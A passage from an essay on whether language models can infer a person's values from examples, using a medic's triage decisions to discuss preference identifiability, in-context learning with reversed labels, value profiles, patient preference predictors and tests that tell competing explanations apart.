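and the twin is about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a medic who wants to save lives and is good at it from one who wants patients to die and is hopeless at it. To do that, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them.

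One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. A law that merely lists every event would also "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists still find better laws. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two theories of gravity that make identical predictions, and accepts that the choice between them makes no practical difference. The choice between preferences does matter if a system uses them to decide how to help. A system that thought the medic wanted patients to die would act very differently from one that thought the medic wanted to save them, even though both could predict the medic perfectly.

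Another objection is that the sensible explanation could be the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is far from the simplest. They point out, for example, that it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But human behaviour is itself complicated, so even the shortest explanation could include all this detail. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed twin.

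The more practical reply is to make some assumptions and test them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is fairly good at the tasks or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of them. They tested both versions on simulated people with known biases who had to navigate a grid. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network used to learn them introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

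*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that people's departures from rationality give an observer extra information about what they want, if the observer models those departures correctly. For example, someone who takes a longer route home to avoid passing a bakery shows that they are tempted by cake but want to avoid eating it. An observer who assumed perfect rationality might instead conclude that the person enjoys long walks.

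We assume that the medic wants to save patients, can tell how bad a wound is, and mostly acts as intended. D4 and D6 are useful after all for testing whether the medic can tell how bad a wound is, because nearly everyone agrees on what a medic should want in those two cases.

A model that only has to predict the medic's choices doesn't need a theory of what the medic wants, but the theory becomes important when the medic makes mistakes. Suppose the medic regularly treats abdominal bleeding too late. The medic may underestimate such wounds, in which case an accurate prediction repeats an error that the medic would want corrected. Or the medic may delay treatment deliberately, thinking these patients are unlikely to survive.

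### What models take from the examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that language models might not use the answers in their examples. The researchers gave models 16 examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels (the answers attached to the examples) with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points for most of the models. Replacing the set of possible labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

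If that held for triage, the medic's actual choices would hardly matter. The model would use the examples to see what the cases looked like and that it had to pick a patient, then choose one based on its training.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reached a different conclusion. Kossen and colleagues varied the number of examples up to the most the prompt could hold, and measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Random labels nearly always reduced that probability on tasks the model could otherwise do, and they made the largest model, Llama 2 70B, worse on all nine tasks. Min and colleagues had mostly used smaller models and a fixed 16 examples, and accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less certain.

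Kossen and colleagues also asked models to identify who had written each message in private conversations between two of the researchers. The models could not have seen these messages in training, yet nearly all did better than chance after reading labelled examples. Examples can therefore teach a model something about particular people that it did not already know.

However, the examples could not completely override training. When Kossen and colleagues reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant negative, the models partly learned the reversal but remained less certain than with normal labels. Their certainty levelled off, so more examples seemed unlikely to close the gap. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. After equal numbers of normal and reversed examples, they tended to follow whichever kind came last.

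Later results on reversed labels are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models shown examples with reversed labels gave the reversed answer 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but that measure is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

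The number of examples may account for part of the disagreement. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) asked models whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models that learned from examples could work out the route but needed examples to discover the swap. With fewer than ten, they could do worse than a model that was nearly guessing. Similarly, a capable model with a strong leaning can do worse than chance at predicting the decisions of a person who disagrees with it, until it has enough examples.

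Following swapped labels is harder than imitating a medic, because it requires the model to use words against their ordinary meaning, while treating the comrade first is unusual at most. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed labels than to take on a persona, which supports this distinction. The clearest failures also come from small or older models, so the strongest current ones may well follow a medic's examples more readily.

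Whether the examples point to one rule seems to matter more. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples, which fit several possible rules, with identifying examples, which fit only one, on two tasks. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples of one kind, and both kinds were tested on the same questions. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters were consistently more accurate with identifying examples, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. These tasks had correct answers and no target person, but the medic's record also fits several possible rules.

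Simple examples may also fail to prepare a model for complicated cases. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight worked examples, then asked them to find the hypotheses that explained a set of observations. Examples as complex as the test problem improved some results, but examples with a single, one-step hypothesis brought no significant improvement. The medic's decisions may have the same limitation, since each needs only one consideration and the new case needs two.

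Putting information in the prompt does at least seem a reasonable way to help a model generalise. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models, on average, generalised better from new information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better for imitating annotators, but they tested on items of the same kind as the training items.

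### What survives in a written description

If a model only copies the surface of its examples, a description of the person's values should be a poor substitute for them, because it leaves out the individual cases. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a description predicts a person's ratings. One language model read some of the person's past ratings and wrote a short value profile, with phrases such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. For comparison, it also made predictions from those past ratings, from demographics and with no information about the person.

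The measure is based on loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. Lower is better. If $L$ is the average loss on held-out ratings, the share of the useful information that a profile preserves is

$$\frac{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{examples}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with examples and 0.85 with a profile. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the reduction from the examples.

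Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the useful information in the examples on all four of the larger datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments. The examples themselves still predicted best. Demographics generally added little, except on political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. The predictions also changed sensibly with the profile. For instance, a profile that put the collective good first led to a prediction that refusing a vaccine is immoral, and one that stressed individual liberty led to the opposite prediction. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, another model could match them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

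A profile contains none of the original cases, so a model can't copy their wording from it. Most of the information survives in the profile anyway, which is good evidence that examples convey more than surface patterns. But Sorensen and colleagues found this with a model they had fine-tuned for the task on other people's ratings. Profiles may work much less well without such training. In Chen, Hong and colleagues' experiment with annotators, written profiles helped much less than the examples did.

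Some of the information that survives may also be quite crude. "High tolerance for offensive language" mainly indicates that a person seldom calls anything toxic, which is close to knowing their most common answer. Sorting everyone into two profiles preserved 60% of the useful information on the toxicity dataset and 51% on political opinions. Eight shared profiles did roughly as well as giving each person their own. In those datasets, then, much of a profile describes a type of person rather than an individual. The moral judgments were harder to sort this way, but that dataset has no real people to imitate, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate "rater".

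They also warn that several sets of values can fit the same ratings, so the model that writes the profile may guess among them. From the medic's six decisions, it could write either "puts the blameless first" or "puts the worst wounds first, then considers blame". Both would read well, but the decisions don't support one more than the other.

### Whether matching a choice respects the person

Doctors and families face a similar question when a patient can't speak. In many places, whoever decides for the patient must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that this is the right decision. A predictor can answer only the factual question, and the 86.7% agreement reported for P4 is relevant only to that question.

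*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposes the P4, describes the view that respecting a patient's autonomy only requires correctly predicting their choice. Critics think the method matters too. Some argue that a prediction should use only information the patient would accept as relevant to their preferences. The P4 meets that standard fairly well because it relies on the patient's own record. An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, relied on broad demographic data, and a patient might reasonably object to having their age or religion decide their treatment. Other critics argue that a machine can't appreciate the reasons and values behind a preference, so it fails to respect the patient even when its prediction is correct.

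*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* recounts a different criticism from Annoni, that an accurate prediction is not enough because autonomy includes taking part in the decision. The P4's defenders accept that autonomy involves more than the outcome, but reply that the system draws on what the patient said and did, and so stays closer to the patient's values than a statistical prediction would. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* agrees with the critics on one point, that a prediction is still a reconstruction however much personal data it uses, and differs in kind from a preference that the patient has formed, thought over and authorised for later use.

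How much these objections matter depends on the alternative. Clear instructions from the patient should have more authority than any prediction. But most people leave no instructions, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes. A relative then has to infer the patient's wishes, as a predictor would, and the patient takes no part in that either. However, the patient may have chosen the relative for the role, and the relative can defend the decision to others. A patient could give a predictor some of the same standing by agreeing to its use in advance and correcting what it infers.

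Reasons also matter for accuracy. Suppose two patients both refused long-term ventilation, one to spare their family the work of caregiving and the other because they dread the ventilator. If a good nursing service becomes available, the first might accept, while the second would still refuse. A model that has learned only that both refuse will be wrong about one of them.

Someone can ask the medic about their reasons, at least before the emergency, so there is little excuse for guessing at them.

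### Tests that tell the explanations apart

A researcher can test this by changing one feature of a case at a time. In D2, the blameless patient was the passenger. The researcher can write a twin of that case in which a drunk passenger grabbed the wheel and the sober driver was blameless, then ask both the medic and the model to decide. A model that has learned to treat passengers first will get the twin wrong. Other pairs should change only something irrelevant, such as the order of the patients or the location, and the answer should stay the same.

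A pair should count as correct only if the model matches the medic on both cases. Guessing by coin toss then succeeds on a quarter of the pairs, compared with half of the individual cases. A model that always picks the passenger fails every pair in which the medic's choice switches from the passenger to the driver.

One test, adapted from the experiments on labels, reverses the choices in the prompt. The researcher keeps the cases but changes the record so that it shows the medic treating the drunk driver and the bomber first. If the model gives the same answer to the new case, the choices in those examples probably had little influence on that answer. Nobody should use the altered record to make decisions on the medic's behalf.

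The model can be tested in a setting that its examples don't cover. The examples might all be about whom to treat first, while the test cases ask who gets the last unit of blood or the only seat on a helicopter. Success would be good evidence that the model can predict the medic's decisions in new kinds of case. A failure is harder to interpret because the medic may also decide differently there. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The medic therefore has to answer the new cases too, ideally twice. Even a model that does well in the first setting may not do well in another. Park and colleagues' fullest prompts predicted people's opinions but gave no advantage in games with real money.

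The useful cases to ask the person about are those where the rules disagree. For the medic, these cases vary how much worse the negligent soldier's wounds are than his comrade's. The table includes a third rule, under which blame outweighs a small difference in severity but not a large one.

| Negligent soldier's wounds | Severity first | Blame first | Blame first unless the difference is large |
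|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Comrade | Comrade | Comrade |
| Slightly worse | Negligent soldier | Comrade | Comrade |
| Far worse | Negligent soldier | Comrade | Negligent soldier |

The researcher can tell the rules apart from the other two cases together, but not from the case with equal wounds. If the medic treats the negligent soldier when his wounds are slightly worse than the comrade's, but treats the comrade when the negligent soldier's wounds are much worse, none of the rules fits, and the researcher should ask why.

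The model should predict the medic's decisions in both cases before the medic answers, once with the six examples and once without any. The researcher can then add the medic's two answers to the pool and test the model on new cases where blame and severity conflict, such as one where a driver who ignored a warning is losing blood faster than his passenger. Better predictions on the new cases would suggest that the model had learned how this medic weighs blame against severity.

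Changing the details of a case can test whether the model has picked up the person's reason. If the medic made the bomber wait because the bomber was dangerous, that preference should disappear when the bomber is unconscious and disarmed, but it should remain if the medic thought the bomber deserved to wait. The model's answers should change only if the medic's would. The model's explanation of its choices is much weaker evidence, since in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* the attribute a model named as decisive was often not the one its choices revealed.

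Passing all these tests would show that the same features affect the medic's choices and the model's, but not that the model cares about the patients, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to a model's behaviour as much as to a person's. Evidence about how the model works internally might help, since two systems can behave identically and still work differently.

A researcher could also write out the rule "blame first unless the difference is large", list what it implies in several cases, and ask the medic to judge it directly. The medic may accept the rule, correct it, or decide that some earlier choices were mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar for value profiles, which people could edit until they endorse them.
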